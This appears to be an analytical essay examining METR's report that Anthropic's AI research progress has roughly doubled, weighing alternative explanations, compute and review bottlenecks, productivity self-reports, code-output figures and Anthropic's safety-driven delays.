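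In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything, and it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the redacted material had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up. Full publication might not have ended the argument, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

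Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026, and according to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

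The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Varying that assumption produced the range of estimates mentioned earlier, from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger. This may be why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

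### Other readings of the same scores

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks much of the rise could be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than their predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Luisa Rodriguez said in a podcast for 80,000 Hours that, after allowing for this gain, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

A rough calculation suggests that his reading is plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year, which makes the earlier trend about 15. At 1.4 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have gained about 21 points in a year, so the jump would have to account for the other 8 or so. Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 points per unit of log compute implies that a gain of this size takes a little over three times the training compute, which is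 a reasonable increase for a new and larger class of model.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and METR says the redacted part made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but nobody without access to that evidence can test his claim.

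The models that came after Mythos provide better evidence on whether the faster progress would last or was a one-time jump. If Mythos had brought only a jump, later scores should have risen at the old slope from a higher starting point. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. dprkay fitted a line with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and found that 1.63 times the earlier slope matched the data quite well. There are too few models since Mythos for the public scores to distinguish 1.6 times the earlier slope with a jump from 1.9 times without one.

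*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation for the change of slope. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale RL, a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

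METR's conclusions are partly compatible with this. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up on a method OpenAI already had, its scores should keep rising along the new line. If better models are speeding up the research that produces the next ones, the line should get steeper again, unless something else holds the research back.

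Public data already support some speed-up. Rodriguez says that Tadepalli checked METR's result against these data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. He still attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does.

### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

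Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the speed-up below a factor of two. A private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

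Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's report, in the documents for its stock-market flotation, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the safety document for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the safety document concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

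The filing adds little to METR's evidence on what limits research, because it is partly a forecast and doesn't break down the causes. A company selling shares also has reasons to slant its account in either direction, since a prospectus has to disclose risks but fast progress attracts investors. McCandlish promised a fuller analysis by Anthropic in a statement on the day METR's report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the statement in full.

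### Why compute can still be the limit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still limit Anthropic, because compute that grows at a steady rate can contribute a great deal to progress without making it accelerate.

Suppose Anthropic's training compute quadruples every year (an invented figure), both before and after October 2025. At 6.5 points per unit of log compute, this growth adds about 9 points a year in both periods.

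| Points per year | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From growth in training compute | 9 | 9 |
| From everything else | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 29 |

In this example, none of the acceleration comes from compute, yet progress would slow by almost a third if training compute stopped growing. The estimate is rough, because the slope of 6.5 includes some gains from better methods and Anthropic's version of the index may be scaled slightly differently from Epoch AI's.

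AI assistance can also make each extra GPU more valuable. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling effective labour raises the progress that one more GPU adds by 46%. It raises the value of an extra researcher with the same assistance by the same proportion, so whichever of the two added more progress before still does. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI assistance raises the value of an extra GPU by more than that of an extra researcher.

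The finding also covers only training compute. A lab can hold the growth of its training runs steady while giving far more chips to experiments, which is the basis of Tadepalli's objection. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. Progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, so on METR's figure it would be about 1.2 times without AI. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli estimates, it would be more than 1.45 times. His estimate makes compute a much more important cause of the speed-up, but most of the evidence that might decide between the two figures is redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

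METR also looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It adds that its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and that it may be missing something important. thezvi writes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" but leaves out this caveat.

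METR also uses "bottleneck" to mean something that would stop progress. A lab can improve very quickly and still have a bottleneck in the sense of an input that returns more per dollar than any other. For example, Anthropic may have enough compute for a year of fast progress and still gain more from extra GPUs than from anything else it could buy.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

If Anthropic's staff are right that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive, a doubling of overall progress seems surprisingly small. The simplest explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work.

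Suppose AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, so the whole project goes about 1.85 times as fast. The one-half share is assumed, since nobody has published the true one, but the example shows that the two figures do not contradict each other.

| Share of the work that goes 12 times as fast | Total speed-up |
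|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.85 |
| 75% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 |

The same arithmetic limits what better assistants can add. A few months earlier, staff had given a figure about half as large for Mythos 5. Going from a 6-fold to a 12-fold speedup on half the work raises the overall speedup from 1.71-fold to 1.85-fold, a gain of 8%. Infinitely fast assistants would raise it to 2-fold. So if Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating, AI must be taking over parts of the work that it didn't do before.

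The self-reports may be too high. They came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

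Even an accurate answer would cover only each person's own work. A researcher who now sets up a test in an afternoon still has to wait for the model to train, and that wait adds to the project's schedule but isn't counted in the researcher's productivity.

### Eight times as much code

Counting lines of code measures output without relying on people's impressions. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

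In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled it under every model he tried. He warns that others at METR disagree with the note, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person has.

Coding is only part of research. Suppose it used to take half of a researcher's time, and that every idea needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could work through only twice as many ideas, and so produce at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so on these assumptions they must have changed how they work and now use more code for each idea.

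They would presumably do this only if the extra code were useful. If code and other work have equal weight and can replace each other about as easily as labour and compute do in Greenblatt's formula, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. If code has a weight of one third, output doubles. These weights are illustrative, and Kwa considers several models in the note.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold and output only doubles. If it takes four times as many, output rises by a factor of 1.4. Code also now takes so little effort to write that people may write programs they would not have bothered with before. A commenter on the forum version of Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas, more quickly, but finding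 good ones about as often as before.

A lab's progress speeds up less than its researchers' output unless compute grows too. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula turns 2.8 times the labour into about 1.8 times the progress. This is close to METR's estimate, but partly by luck, given how many assumptions went into it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is a reason not to trust any of these formulas very far.

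### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, which goes beyond helping researchers write code. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in Claude's judgement of research could affect the index as well as the research.

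Work that Claude leads cannot explain most of a doubling. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the total speedup would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The timing does not fit either, because the slope of Anthropic's scores changed around October 2025, and four months later Claude still led less than 1% of the work. Both points are consistent with what staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has only begun to make fully autonomous contributions.

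The index could still become the most important of these measures, because it tracks the part of the work that AI has not yet taken over. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that this research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. A lab would hand over the best-specified tasks first, so the later ones may take longer. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

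Tests of public models can't settle how quickly that will change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's results for the skills that matter to AI research. They find that these skills are improving and becoming harder to measure. Labs also use new models internally before outsiders can test them, so public tests may cover models that the labs have already replaced.

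### Experiments, review and judgement

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI assistance they try far more of them. The example lab shows what happens to the limit on research when setting up an experiment takes little time.

Suppose the lab's 200 researchers each work 250 days a year and spend half that time setting up tests. If each test takes a day and a half to set up, they can prepare about 16,700 a year. The cluster could complete 43,000 tests a year on models with 7 billion parameters, so researchers' time is the limit and many GPUs sit idle. If AI makes setup 12 times as fast, the researchers could prepare 200,000 tests a year, but the cluster could still complete only 43,000. The lab would then run 2.6 times as many tests as before, and GPUs would become the limit.

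At 70 billion parameters, however, the same cluster can complete only 430 tests a year, far fewer than the researchers could already set up. Faster coding would hardly increase the number of these large tests, though it could save some of them from bugs. A lab whose ideas need large tests will therefore notice a shortage of GPUs much sooner after adopting AI assistants than a lab that can judge its ideas with small ones.

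The assistants also need chips, but not many. At the earlier price of $15 per million tokens, an agent that generates 500,000 tokens to set up a test costs $7.50, compared with $10,200 for training the 7-billion-parameter model. Even 100 attempts would cost only $750. The assistants therefore increase demand for compute mainly by making more experiments possible.

Buying more GPUs would relieve this shortage until the lab produced more results than its researchers could check. If checking a result takes two hours and each of the 200 researchers can spend half the working year on it, they can check 100,000 results a year. The lab would reach that limit with about 2.3 times its present cluster, which would cost roughly $580 million more a year. It could also have AI models check results, but then it would need to know how often they miss a mistake, just as it needs to check a model used as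 a grader.

AI could make good judgement more or less valuable, depending on how much it costs to test ideas. Another researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If a carefully chosen idea succeeds 10% of the time and a casual one 2%, testing ten casual ideas gives an 18% chance of at least one success, but takes ten times the compute of testing one careful choice. With small models, that raises the cost from $10,200 to $102,000, which a lab may gladly pay to save a week of a researcher's time. With 70-billion-parameter models, the cost rises from $1 million to $10 million. When tests are that expensive, a lab can't simply try everything, so having more ideas makes it more important to choose well.

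### Waiting on purpose

Safety work can also limit how fast research moves, because a lab may refuse to use a model it hasn't yet studied. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, that AI-assisted research may improve its models faster than the company can develop and check the matching safety measures.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic, which he runs, has already taken. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. At twice the old pace, six weeks of research produces about as much progress as three months did before, though Anthropic's other research can continue. During the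 delay, adding GPUs or capabilities researchers would not make that training run start sooner.

When Anthropic finishes training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it also now waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training its three recent internal models within about three months of each other, so under the longer wait a new model might not start helping with research until its successor had finished training. People and older models would have to do more of the research during the wait, so hiring another researcher would be worth more.
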